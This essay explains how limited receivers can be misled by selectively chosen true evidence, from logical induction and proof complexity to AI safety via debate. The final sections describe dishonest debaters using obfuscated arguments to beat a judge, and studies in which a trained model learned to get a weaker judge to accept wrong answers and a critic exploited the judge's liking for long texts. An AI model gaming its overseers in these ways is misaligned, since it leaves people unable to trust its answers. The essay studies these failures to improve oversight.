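The usual rule for conditioning may not work on her credences on a given day. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine that on day 17 she gives credence 0.12 to "x and y" but only 0.01 to y, because she hasn't yet learned how the two are related. Dividing the first by the second would give x a probability of 1,200% given y. They cap such ratios at 1. They then prove that if she conditions her current credences each day on a growing list of axioms that a fast program can produce, the conditional credences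 also satisfy the criterion, as long as the axioms are consistent with the rest. Conditioning is therefore harmless if the credences she conditions keep improving as she thinks.

The troll also fails for a deeper reason, which is that he needs a victim who gives zero credence to all the theorems of arithmetic being true together. A logical inductor who starts without the axioms of arithmetic gives this a positive credence in the limit. She can do so because no algorithm can compute her limiting credences, although her credences on any particular day are computable. The drawback is that she is incoherent along the way. On a given day her credences in x and not-x may add up to more than 1, which Demski ruled out in the argument about an honest speaker.

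The averaging rule from the courtroom example holds approximately here. For a sequence of sentences that a fast program can write down, the gap between her credence in the nth sentence on day n and the credence she expects, on that day, to have in it on some later day shrinks to zero as n grows. So if she can see that a sender is about to raise her credence, she learns to raise it beforehand.

Demski, who set out his argument about an honest speaker in *Thinking About Filtered Evidence Is (Very!) Hard*, has also claimed that logical induction can cope with selected evidence without modelling the source. The example of the twenty digits shows how this might work. Suppose the receiver faces a new sum every day, with digits that are hard to compute. The sender immediately proves all the digits that are 5 or more and proves the others a week later. A contract on each hidden digit pays 10 cents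 times the digit.

If she ignores the selection, she prices each contract at 45 cents, although the hidden digits average 2 and so the contracts pay 20 cents on average. A trader can sell one contract, wait a week, gain about 25 cents and repeat. This assumes that the trader can tell from the prices which digits he has already proved. She can stop these losses only by lowering her price towards 20 cents. She then counts each hidden digit as 2, as the suspicious receiver did, without anyone having to work out what the sender wants or how he chooses.

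Demski's claim seems right for cases like this one, where the sender repeats himself and the truth comes out later. It is much weaker if he never proves the low digits. In some of the worlds that remain open, every hidden digit is a 9, and a trader who has sold the contracts is deep in debt and so has not exploited the market. The receiver can therefore go on pricing hidden digits at 4.5 forever. The method also doesn't help much with a single conjecture that she has to judge next week, because the traders have had no chance to learn from the sender's earlier selections.

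### Extensions, and a theory of choice

The principles of logical induction do not depend on logic, and *A measure-theoretic generalization of logical induction* (Kosoy, 2017) applies them in a setting more general than sentences and theories. *Math for AI safety* (2026), a survey for mathematicians, still presents logical induction as one answer to the question of how to assign probabilities to unproved statements. The survey raises this question in connection with programs that search for proofs to decide whether to cooperate with one another. The search shows only whether a program has found the proof within its budget, whereas a logical inductor's price could also indicate how likely the statement is.

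A receiver usually has to act as well as believe, and logical induction does not cover how she should choose or which questions she should think about first. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) gives an account of decisions that does not assume logical omniscience. In this account, a hypothesis recommends actions and predicts their rewards. A rational agent tests every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follows those whose recommended actions yield the predicted rewards.

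Suppose the receiver chooses every day between a sure 50 cents and a ticket that pays $1 if some mathematical claim is true. The sender shows her a lemma whenever he wants her to take the ticket. One hypothesis is that following his advice will earn her 80 cents a day on average. If she tests it and averages only 30 cents a day, she stops relying on it and goes back to the sure 50 cents. She doesn't need a credence about each claim or a theory of how he picks his lemmas. But she learns his record by taking some bad tickets, and she will occasionally take more of them because she must keep testing every hypothesis.

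The theory also covers agents who are learning about each other. Assuming that such agents are omniscient can lead to contradictions, because each agent's situation includes predictions of its own choices. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem, a game theory result about which patterns of behaviour repeated interaction can sustain. Such theorems typically allow many patterns, so a receiver who is rational in the theory's sense could end up in very different long-run relationships with the same sender.

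## Why facts are easier to check than to find, and when a proof protects the receiver

A receiver doesn't need to learn a sender's record if she can check his answer herself. In October 1903 the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole presented a paper on the number 2⁶⁷ − 1 to the American Mathematical Society. As the Mathematical Association of America tells the story, he said nothing while he worked out 2⁶⁷ − 1 by hand, then multiplied 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287 and got the same number. He told E. T. Bell in 1911 that finding the factors had taken him "three years of Sundays."

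Cole's *On the Factoring of Large Numbers* (1903) describes how he found the factors of 2⁶⁷ − 1. He checked the first sixteen million whole numbers and found no factor. He then looked for two squares that differ by 2⁶⁷ − 1, because a² − b² = (a − b)(a + b). He worked out which remainders a could leave when divided by small numbers, which narrowed the candidates to the form 1,323,536,760x + 1,160,932,384. Further tests left x = 287, which gave him a and then both factors. His audience could check the result with one multiplication, without following the search.

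They didn't have to trust Cole either. Édouard Lucas had already announced that, by his calculations, 2⁶⁷ − 1 and 2⁸⁹ − 1 were both composite. Cole supposes that Lucas used his own test, which can show that a number is composite without finding its factors. Lucas was right about the first number, but 2⁸⁹ − 1 is prime. A reader would have had to repeat a long calculation to find out which claim was true.

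A computer can now factor 2⁶⁷ − 1 in a few seconds, as MacTutor's *Frank Nelson Cole* notes, so this sender would have no advantage today, though he still would with numbers of several hundred digits. Multiplying two such numbers is easy, but nobody has published a fast method for recovering them from their product on an ordinary computer. The Defiant's *Aaronson Qualifies Unverified AI Factoring Rumors* (2026) found no public confirmation of rumours that OpenAI or Anthropic had such a method.

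### P, NP and the status of the question

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an efficient method can solve, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short proof that an efficient method can check. In *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Anyone given their names can check the 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a group that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300.

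A problem is NP-hard if an efficient method for it would yield an efficient method for every problem in NP. Researchers usually prove this with a reduction, which is a quick way to turn each case of a known NP-hard problem into a case of the new problem with the same answer. An NP-hard problem that is also in NP, such as the friends problem, is called NP-complete. Factoring is in NP, but nobody has shown that it is NP-hard.

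Whether P equals NP was still open on 3 December 2026, when Fortnow wrote that he believes they differ and doesn't expect to see a proof in his lifetime. A week earlier, Aaronson (2026) had written in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he felt a proof was "not far".

Aaronson's credence in P ≠ NP shows how theorems change an expert's beliefs when the expert is not logically omniscient. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that solving 3-SAT, an NP-complete problem about logical formulas, takes time exponential in the number of variables. Anthropic's *A 2ᵒ⁽ⁿ⁾ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) refuted it, as did OpenAI at about the same time. In November both companies proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) reports that the refutation lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95% and the proof raised it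 to 96%.

In the first change, Aaronson learned a consequence of P = NP, since P = NP would imply that the hypothesis is false. If he was conditioning, his credence in P = NP went from 0.03 to 0.03/(0.03 + 0.97q), where q is the chance he gave the hypothesis of failing even if P ≠ NP. For the result to be 0.05, q must be about 0.59. With q at 0.2, his credence would have risen to 0.13. Aaronson gave his figures casually, and they may not come from any such calculation.

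The refutation does not help a sender in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. The observable universe has about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. Fortnow warns of the same gap between theory and practice for P and NP. P could equal NP even if the algorithm that proved it were too slow to use, or the two could differ while existing programs solved most of the cases people care about.

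### Regularities in familiar data

Cole's audience learned something from two numbers that anyone could have written down. Economists have studied a similar effect with data. *Fact-Free Learning* (2005), by Aragones, Gilboa and colleagues, starts from the idea that people may be surprised by a regularity in things they have known for some time. The economists attribute this partly to computational complexity. They prove that it is computationally hard to find, in a body of data, a small set of variables that achieves a given R², the share of the variation in an outcome that a linear formula in those variables accounts for.

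Suppose a receiver has a table of countries with 100 variables for each. She could choose ten of those variables in about 17 trillion ways. If a sender names ten that predict economic growth well, the receiver can confirm their R² with one quick calculation. She may then change her mind about growth, even though every number was already in her table.

But she can't tell from that calculation whether the regularity means anything. Suppose she wants to explain which of 20 countries had a revolution, and the table lists 1,000 yes-or-no attributes that are no better than coin flips. Each attribute has a 0.6% chance of matching the revolution record for at least 16 of the 20 countries. On average, about six will match that well, and the chance that at least one does is over 99%. The sender can show her such an attribute and let her verify all 20 countries. To judge it, she would have to know how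 many attributes he had tried, as with the sender who ran an unknown number of experiments.

### Choosing the most persuasive true facts

Wojtowicz (2024), in *When and Why is Persuasion Hard?*, asks how hard it is for a sender to choose which facts to show a receiver. The receiver assigns a probability to each possible state on a list. Each fact rules out some of the states, and she conditions on the facts the sender shows her. The sender wants to know whether any selection of his facts would raise her credence in a target claim to a given threshold. With 100 facts, there are about 10³⁰ selections.

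A proposed selection is easy to check, because the sender only has to cross out the excluded states and recalculate her credence. The problem is therefore in NP. Wojtowicz argues that it is also NP-hard, which would make it NP-complete. He compares it to proving theorems, which he also calls NP-complete. That comparison holds only for proofs up to a stated length, since no algorithm can decide in general which sentences are provable.

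His proof of hardness doesn't work. It starts from exact cover, the problem of deciding whether some of the sets in a given collection together contain every element exactly once. He creates a state for each element, a duplicate of each of those states, and a target state, z, all equally likely. There is one fact for each set, and it rules out every state except those for elements in the set, the duplicates for elements outside it, and z.

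The receiver becomes certain of z if no element belongs to all the chosen sets and the chosen sets together contain every element. Wojtowicz takes the first condition to mean that the sets don't overlap, which is wrong for three or more sets. For example, the sets {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3} have no element common to all three, but each pair shares one, so there is no exact cover. The three facts still rule out everything except z, so her credence in z rises from 1/7 to 1.

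The construction also has a more basic flaw, which is that showing another fact can never lower the receiver's credence in z, because every fact leaves z possible. The sender should therefore always show everything, and he can check with one calculation whether that is enough. All the cases Wojtowicz constructs are therefore easy, so they could capture the difficulty of exact cover only if P equalled NP.

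The result is correct, but the reduction that proves it is not the one in his paper. It uses set cover, the NP-complete problem of deciding whether some k of n given sets together contain every element, where k is less than n. Each element represents an objection to the target claim. The fact for a set answers the objections in that set, but it also rules out one of n ways the claim could be true. Each of these ways has weight 1, and each objection has weight n, except for one additional objection that has weight 1 and that no fact can answer. Dividing by the total weight turns the weights into probabilities.

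If the facts leave any of the heavier objections unanswered, the receiver's credence is below 1/2, because the claim weighs at most n and the objections weigh at least n + 1. If j facts answer all the heavier objections, her credence is (n − j)/(n − j + 1), which falls as j rises. The sender can therefore reach the threshold (n − k)/(n − k + 1), which is at least 1/2, exactly when k or fewer sets together cover every element. This means that a fast way to choose facts would also be a fast way to solve set cover.

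For the same three sets with k = 2, the threshold is 1/2.

| Facts shown | Weight of the claim | Weight of the objections | Her credence in the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 10 | 0.23 |
| Any one | 2 | 4 | 0.33 |
| Any two | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| All three | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Without the last objection, any two facts would make her certain, and in larger cases the sender would have no reason to answer the objections with as few facts as possible.

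In this model, the sender lacks computing power. The receiver calculates every probability perfectly, and her only mistake is to ignore why the sender chose those facts. She would already have conditioned on all the public facts, so nobody could move her by repeating some of them. The result therefore can't explain why people are open to persuasion even when all the relevant information is public, though Wojtowicz suggests that it helps to do so. Explaining that requires a receiver who has the facts but hasn't put them together, like the people in *Fact-Free Learning*.

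NP-hardness also gives the receiver only weak protection. It means that no efficient method solves every case if P ≠ NP, but a sender needs to solve only his own. In the example with twenty digits, he just shows the high ones. Wojtowicz grants that cherry-picking is easy in some settings, such as when each fact is a random measurement and the question is whether the true average is above some value.

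### Senders whose rule the receiver knows

Choosing evidence can be even harder if the receiver takes into account how it was chosen. Hoefer, Manurangsi and Psomas (2020), in *Algorithmic Persuasion with Evidence*, consider a sender who tells the receiver in advance which evidence he will show in each possible state. Some evidence is available only in some states, and he can't forge any. The receiver then accepts or rejects his claim. Unless P = NP, no efficient method can guarantee the sender much more than 1/n of the best achievable chance of acceptance, where n is the number of states.

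The difficulty disappears if at least one message is available in every state. Hoefer and colleagues give silence as an example. Most senders can stay silent, so this severe hardness result probably has little bearing on ordinary persuasion. The problem is also easy if the sender can prove any true statement about which state holds.

In the courtroom model, where the sender can design any test he likes, finding his best strategy when the receiver has many options is again easy in some cases and hard in others. *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion* gives an efficient method for finding it if the options' payoffs are independent and all follow the same distribution. If the distributions differ, calculating exactly how well he can do is #P-hard. But he can get close to the best result by working from a random sample of cases, if the receiver will follow a recommendation that is very slightly worse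 for her than another option.

### Moving only on a complete proof

Hoefer and colleagues also let the receiver go first, by announcing which evidence will convince her. Finding the best such rule is NP-hard, and so is finding one guaranteed to be much more than half as accurate. She can guarantee half by ignoring the evidence and always giving the answer that is more likely to be right.

In mathematics she can use a simpler rule and change her mind only when she sees a complete proof that she can check. If the axioms are true and she makes no mistakes, no sender can lead her to a false answer, whatever his goals or computing power. Demski's troll cannot change her mind, because "x implies y" neither proves nor refutes x.

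The rule can leave her estimate much less accurate than it could be. Applied to the sum of the twenty digits, it keeps her estimate at 90 until she has seen all twenty proofs. That is closer to the true sum of 78 than the naive receiver's 109.5, but further from it than the 82 that a suspicious receiver would reach from the same nine digits. A sender who doesn't want her to learn the true sum only has to withhold one proof. He can also choose which questions to settle for her, and if he never sends a proof, she learns nothing.

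For some questions, the sender may have no short proof to send. He can prove that a network contains 300 users who are all friends with each other by naming them. But if there is no such group, nobody knows a way to prove it that is short for every network.

She also has to check that he has proved the right claim. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, points out that someone may translate a theorem into Lean incorrectly, so that the computer verifies a different theorem. Szeider compared OpenAI's Lean statement with its paper refuting the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The statement is correct and refutes the hypothesis, but its limit on the running time is weaker than the paper's. A receiver who ran the checker would therefore not have verified the paper's limit.

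### Proofs that the receiver can question

A receiver can learn more without giving up protection if she can question the sender. In the 1980s, Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced interactive proofs, in which a receiver with limited computing power sends random challenges to a sender who may have unlimited power. A proof system is complete if an honest sender can convince her of any true claim it covers. It is sound if no strategy gives a sender more than a small chance of convincing her of a false claim.

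Suppose a sender claims that two networks of 1,000 points have different structures, so that relabelling the points of one can never produce the other. The receiver cannot try every relabelling, so she secretly picks one of the networks by tossing a coin, shuffles its labels, and asks the sender which network she started from. If their structures differ, he can work it out. If they are the same, the shuffled copy contains no clue, so he has a 1 in 2 chance of answering correctly once and a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of doing so twenty times in a row.

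With a lemma, the receiver had no good way to judge how likely the sender would be to show it if his claim were false. Here she has an upper limit on that probability, and it holds for every sender. If her credence in the claim was 0.01 and an honest sender would certainly have taken the test, twenty right answers raise it to 99.99%. Even if senders with false claims always take the test and those with true claims take it only one time in a thousand, twenty right answers raise her credence to 91%, and ten more raise it above 99.99%.

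The receiver must keep her coin tosses secret and take part in the test herself. If the sender ran the test millions of times with an accomplice and published only a perfect run, a reader of that record would face the usual selection problem.

Interactive proofs can also protect the receiver from the sender who showed a million true rows of a truth table and hid the false one. In 1990 Carsten Lund, Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan introduced a method, now called the sum-check protocol, that lets a sender prove how many rows are true. It works even for a simple formula such as "x or y", which is true in three of its four rows. Suppose the sender claims it is true in all four.

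The receiver writes 1 for true and 0 for false, which turns the formula into x + y − xy. She asks the sender for the total over both values of y, as an expression in x. The correct expression is x + 1, which equals 1 when x = 0 and 2 when x = 1, so three rows are true. The sender needs his values to add up to 4, so he has to send a different expression, such as 2x + 1.

She now picks a random number for x from a million possibilities, say 5. His expression gives 11, although the correct value is 6. She asks for the formula at x = 5 as an expression in y. Its values at y = 0 and y = 1 must add up to 11, so he sends y + 5. She picks another random number, 7, for y, and his expression gives 12. She then puts x = 5 and y = 7 into the formula herself and gets 5 + 7 − 35 = −23 instead of 12, so she knows he lied.

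He escapes detection only if one of her random numbers is a point where his false expression equals the correct one. Two different straight lines meet at most once, so his chance is at most 2 in a million.

The formula with 20 variables takes 20 rounds. If each variable appears in it at most ten times and the receiver picks from a billion numbers, the chance that she accepts a false count is at most 1 in 5 million. The proof covers every row of the table, including the one the sender would like to hide, even though she never looks at the table. The sender has to add up all the rows, which is easy for 20 variables but infeasible for 100, at least if he does it row by row.

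Adi Shamir soon extended the technique to every problem that a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. This requires only one sender, rather than a debate between two. The method doesn't help with a question like the twin prime conjecture, which no known finite calculation would settle.

### How much a proof tells a receiver with limited time

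In standard information theory, as in the ordinary Bayesian model, a proof gives a receiver no information. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff proposed knowledge complexity, which instead measures how much the receiver gains from a conversation beyond what she could have computed efficiently on her own. A proof is zero-knowledge if she could have produced a realistic record of the conversation without the sender.

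The test with the two networks has this property if she follows the rules. She already knows which network she shuffled, so she could have written down the correct answers herself. She becomes convinced that the networks differ but learns nothing else from the sender.

Cole's and Lucas's results differ in the same way. She can efficiently test whether a large number is composite, so telling her only that it is composite gives her no knowledge in this sense. Telling her the factors does give her knowledge if factoring is hard. The smaller factor of 2⁶⁷ − 1 is only 28 binary digits long, but with it she can find the other by one division.

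Knowledge complexity is a poor guide to persuasion because it counts anything the receiver could compute efficiently as something she already knows. Any calculator can compute the digits of a square root, so by this measure the naive receiver learned nothing from the nine high digits, even though they raised her estimate by 19.5.

In 2026, Marc Finzi and colleagues proposed a measure that takes the observer's time limit into account. They look for the shortest description of some data that combines a program that runs within the limit with whatever the program fails to predict. They call the length of the program the data's epiplexity. It measures the structure that the observer could learn, while the unpredicted part looks like noise to her. The output of a good random-number program seems to be all noise, even though a short program produced it, because she doesn't have time to discover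 how. On this account, computation can create information, and the amount depends on the order of the data. But a sender can mislead her with data of high epiplexity, because epiplexity doesn't measure whether what she learns brings her closer to the truth about the question she cares about.

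## Whether an opposing sender corrects the picture

So far the receiver has faced one sender at a time. A second sender with the opposite aim might show her what the first leaves out, so that she reaches the truth without working out anyone's motives.

Adding an opposing sender works for the sum of twenty digits. Suppose one sender wants a high estimate and the other wants a low one. Both know every digit, and they take turns proving the value of one digit, each starting with the digits that help them most. The receiver is as naive as before and counts each hidden digit as 4.5.

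| Digits each sender has proved | Her estimate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90 |
| 3 | 89 |
| 6 | 83 |
| 9 | 79 |

The sender who wants a high estimate then has no helpful digits left, and the last two low digits bring the receiver's estimate to the true sum, 78. One sender alone could have pushed it up to 109.5 or down to 58.5. Two opposing senders offset each other because the best digit for one, 9, is as far from 4.5 as the best digit for the other, 0.

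### When one side gains more per turn

In an appendix to their 2022 paper, Christiano and colleagues construct a sum on which this kind of debate fails. We can take its terms to be f(x)/x^(2/3) for x = 1, 2, 3, …, as in the earlier infinite sum, but with each f(x) equal to 2 with probability 1/3 and −1 with probability 2/3. These values average zero, so the receiver's estimate starts at 0. The true sum is almost surely finite and probably lies within about 5 of zero.

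The two senders again take turns, and each shows the largest term that helps him. About one term in three is positive, so the kth positive term is near position 3k in the sum and adds about 2/(3k)^(2/3), or 0.96/k^(2/3). Negative terms are twice as common, so the kth negative term is near position 1.5k and subtracts about 1/(1.5k)^(2/3), or 0.76/k^(2/3). The sender who wants a high estimate therefore gains about 0.2/k^(2/3) in round k, and the sum of these gains grows without limit. The receiver's estimate is about 60 after a million rounds and about 600 after a billion.

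Both senders tell the truth and get equal time, but one has fewer, larger terms to show. If the other sender could show two terms for every one the first shows, they would work through the sum at the same pace. The receiver would then have seen every term up to some point, and her estimate would settle on the true value. But to set that rule, she has to know how common each kind of term is, and for most questions she won't know what each side has left to show. Christiano and his co-authors add that a similar construction makes a debate swing back and forth forever.

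### Debates in which nobody can lie

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study finite debates of this kind. Their debaters can reveal only true facts. The judge updates correctly on the content of each fact but ignores why the debaters chose it.

When the facts bear on the question independently, each one multiplies the judge's odds by some factor. Suppose she starts at even odds on a claim. One side has three facts that each multiply the odds by 4, and the other has twenty that each multiply them by 0.7. All the facts together give odds of 64 × 0.7²⁰, or about 0.05, so her credence should be 5%. After each side has presented three facts, her odds are 64 × 0.7³, or about 22, and her credence is 96%. She gets the right answer only if the debate lasts long enough for the second side to present its weaker facts.

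Kovařík and Carey prove that a debate always reaches the truth if the question depends on no more facts than each debater has turns, since either debater can then reveal everything relevant. With one more relevant fact, the error can be as large as possible. Suppose the claim is that ten statements are all true, and the judge considers each one 50% likely. If the claim is true, the honest debater has to reveal all ten facts, while the opponent can use every turn on irrelevant ones. With five turns each, the judge ends up giving the true claim a probability of 1/32.

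The truth table with a million rows has the same asymmetry. An opponent who knows the one row where the formula is false can end the debate by showing it, but a sender defending a formula that is true in every row may have to show all of them.

The outcome of some debates depends on who speaks last. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of ten unlikely statements are true, and in fact all ten are. Each time a debater reveals that one is true, the judge's answer flips, and she is confident in the new answer because she doesn't expect any more of the statements to be true. Kovařík and Carey suggest testing for this problem by reversing the order of the speakers. If that changes the result a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth.

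An opponent has an easier time against Demski's troll, because the troll's simplest proof of "x implies y" already contains a proof of y. The opponent cancels the troll's effect on the receiver's credence by showing her that proof of y. He needs one theorem for each of the troll's, and he doesn't have to discover any of them.

### Reducing a dispute to one step

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) reach a much more optimistic result in *AI safety via debate*. They propose training AI systems by having two of them argue before a human judge, and they analyse the debate as a proof system. The debaters can lie, but each has to commit to an answer that the other can attack.

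One of their examples is a debate about the number of primes up to some limit, and the same method works on the twenty digits. Suppose a sender claims that the digits add up to 90. He must say how much of the 90 comes from the first ten digits and how much from the last ten. The true figures are 37 and 41, so at least one of his must be wrong. His opponent picks a wrong one, the sender splits that figure in turn, and they continue until only one digit is in dispute.

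| Square roots in dispute | The sender's figure | True figure |
|---|---|---|
| 101 to 120 | 90 | 78 |
| 111 to 120 | 53 | 41 |
| 116 to 120 | 27 | 15 |
| 116 to 118 | 24 | 12 |
| 118 only | 6 | 0 |

The receiver now calculates that √118 is 10.862780…, so its sixth decimal digit is 0 and the sender has lost. She had to calculate only one square root instead of twenty, and check some additions. If the sender had claimed 78, he could have given the true figure at every split, and his opponent would have had no false figure to challenge.

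The saving grows with the size of the problem. Debaters who disagree about the number of primes up to 2¹⁰⁰ need only about a hundred rounds to narrow their dispute to a single number, although the range contains about 10³⁰ numbers. The judge then tests whether that number is prime.

An efficient judge working alone can answer the questions in P. If one sender gives her a short proof, she can also answer those in NP. A two-turn debate can settle whether some statement survives every possible reply, and longer debates add replies to those replies. Irving and colleagues prove that with optimal play, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the same class of limited-memory problems that Shamir's one-sender proofs cover. Their proof uses a standard theorem that every such problem can be expressed as alternating statements and replies. Shamir's receiver needs random challenges and some algebra,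 whereas the debate judge only has to assess a finished debate.

Debate succeeds here because every dispute ends in a step that the judge can check. A dispute over the infinite sum never reaches such a step, because a sender who lies about the total can tell the truth about the first million terms and hide the whole error in the remainder. If his opponent challenges the remainder, he can do the same again. In Christiano and colleagues' example, neither sender even states a total. Everything they say is true, so neither can refute the other, and the error comes from how the receiver fills in the terms she hasn't seen.

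The theorem also assumes that both debaters play optimally, however much computation this takes. To find the false half of a claim about 10³⁰ numbers, the opponent must be able to count the primes in each half. Irving and colleagues hope that, in general, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", but they say that only experiments can show where this holds.

### Errors that neither side can find

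Before Cole factored 2⁶⁷ − 1, Lucas had announced that it was composite, so an opponent who trusted him would know that anyone calling it prime was wrong. Suppose a sender argued that it was prime because it had no prime factor below 6 billion and none between 6 billion and its square root, about 12 billion. The opponent would know that at least one of these statements was false, but not which.

The opponent can only guess at each split. After about 34 rounds, the receiver tests the one number left, and the chance that it is the actual factor, 193,707,721, is about 1 in 12 billion. The sender almost certainly wins, even though the opponent knew from the start that the sender was wrong.

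In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano called this the problem of obfuscated arguments. Their example uses a much larger number, but they grant that a judge could learn to distrust that particular argument, because testing whether a number is prime is known to be much easier than finding its factors. They were more worried by people's debates about physics problems, such as one about a ball on a string. For every problem they studied, it seemed possible to build a dishonest argument that a judge couldn't distinguish from an honest one.

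The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that is probably true if his answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if his answer is wrong. He argues that the subclaim holds and supports his answer, then repeats this many times. If his answer is wrong, he will have collected many false assumptions that make it easy to defend, and neither he nor his opponent will know which ones are false.

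The honest debater can only reply that there is probably an error somewhere. But a dishonest opponent can say the same about a long honest argument, and the honest arguments in these debates were long. In one pair of examples, each argument already had around 30 steps when less than half of it was written out. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure about a single step.

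Barnes and Christiano conclude that when the debaters' computing power is limited, a judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters could verify with their own resources. In theory, this reduces the class of problems debate can settle from PSPACE to MA, a version of NP in which the checker can use randomness. Their physics evidence is informal, but the factoring example alone shows that knowing an argument is wrong doesn't always help a debater refute it.

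An obfuscated argument contains a false step, so a sender who has to prove everything he says can't use one. But he could use another trick that Barnes and Christiano describe, in which a debater makes several correct claims that together suggest something false. His opponent has to pick one claim to dispute, but none of them is wrong. Barnes and Christiano's remedy is to add a question to each round about which answer the claims in that round really favour. If a sender had shown nine high digits, his opponent could use this question to point out that eleven others were missing.

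### Giving each part of an argument a probability

Debaters could avoid obfuscation by writing everything out. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) designed debates in which an honest debater can always win in a polynomial number of steps, even against a dishonest one who takes exponentially many. But the debaters have to write the whole argument in a form that a person could judge, so they lose the main advantage of the prime-counting debate, which is that almost all of the argument stays unwritten.

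In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) keep that advantage by letting the opponent express doubt without locating the error. A prover splits his claim into parts, and an estimator gives each part a probability. The prover then picks one part and says whether its probability is too high or too low. They split that part in the same way, and in the last round the judge checks a statement directly. If the prover is right about the direction of the estimator's error, he gains more the bigger the error is.

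Suppose the prover claims that a composite number is prime, and divides its possible factors into ten ranges. The estimator knows that one range contains a factor but not which one, so he gives each range a probability of 0.1. If the prover doesn't know either, he will probably pick a range with no factor in it, where the estimator is off by only 0.1. If the same thing happens in the next round, the error is 0.01. The prover therefore gains very little by defending a falsehood whose flaw he can't find.

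Brown-Cohen and his co-authors prove that the estimator can do nearly this well on average against any dishonest prover, with not much more computation than the prover uses. The estimator's probabilities only have to be good enough that this prover can't find the mistakes in them, much as a logical inductor's prices only have to be good enough that the traders can't exploit them.

An honest prover needs a further assumption, called stability, to be sure of winning. Suppose the estimator assigns each part of an argument a probability of at most ε of being wrong. The argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion then changes with probability at most ρ × ε. For example, if two-thirds of the studies of a drug find that it works, a quarter of those would have to be wrong before they were no longer a majority. The claim that most studies favour the drug is therefore stable with ρ = 4, no matter how many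 studies there are.

Mathematical proofs are at the other extreme, because a single error breaks them. If a proof has q steps and no two errors occur together, its conclusion loses its support with probability q × ε. So ρ equals q, the least stable an argument with q parts can be. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that their method takes less work than writing out the full argument when ρ is much smaller than q, so it offers little for ordinary proofs but suits conclusions that rest on many separate pieces of evidence.

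The estimator may reject a correct argument if it is unstable, but he doesn't need stability to resist a false one. The definition has changed. The July 2026 version of the paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrects an error in the main theorem of an earlier preprint. Three of the current co-authors found and fixed the error.

### Language models arguing before weaker judges

Researchers have tested debate with AI language models as the senders and people or weaker models as the receivers. None of the language-model experiments described here limits the senders to true statements. They test whether an opponent exposes false claims, not whether it corrects for a selective choice of true ones.

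Irving and colleagues' 2018 image experiment did have such a limit. Two agents competed to convince a simple classifier which handwritten digit was in a picture. They did this by revealing pixels, which they couldn't falsify. The classifier's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. This is encouraging, but a small picture is a favourable case because a short list of facts contains the whole answer, as with the twenty digits.

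Results with language models have varied. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) contrasts two studies from 2024. Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debate helped when the arguers had evidence the judge couldn't see. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found little or no effect when a weak judge could see the same information as the arguers.

Elasky and his co-authors also let the judge see everything. A stronger model proposes a solution to a programming problem or a logic puzzle and argues for it. In debates, a critic agrees or disagrees with the solution. A weaker judge then decides whether the solution is correct. The researchers score the judge on how well it identifies both correct and incorrect solutions, and compare debates with sessions that have no critic.

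| Arguer and judge | Task | Problems each solves alone | Change in the judge's score with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 74% and 65% | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 63% and 13% | +14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Logic | 61% and 29% | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | 68% and 59% | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | 65% and 52% | −0.2 points |

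The last two changes could easily be due to chance, and the first drops to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. Where debate helped, it mostly made the judge better at rejecting wrong solutions. Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's opening statement rather than later rounds of argument.

The pairs that benefited were those in which the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarizing them. Elasky and colleagues treat this explanation as a hypothesis because they had only five pairs. An opponent can also make a receiver less careful. In the samples of correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, gpt-oss-20B had done its own checking in 67–82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16–31% with one.

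Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model on competition-style mathematics problems, rewarding it when a weaker judge accepted its answers. The judge could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. When the model had no opponent, its accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell as it learned to get the judge to accept wrong answers. With a critic arguing against it, accuracy reached 74.7% and held up for much longer. Training on the correct answers, with no judge, gave 77.3%.

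The critic misled the judge too. In early runs, its objections grew longer, and it won almost every debate because the judge favoured long texts. Kenton and colleagues had to impose limits of up to 150 words to keep the debates balanced. As with the infinite sum, giving each side a turn was not enough to make the debate fair.

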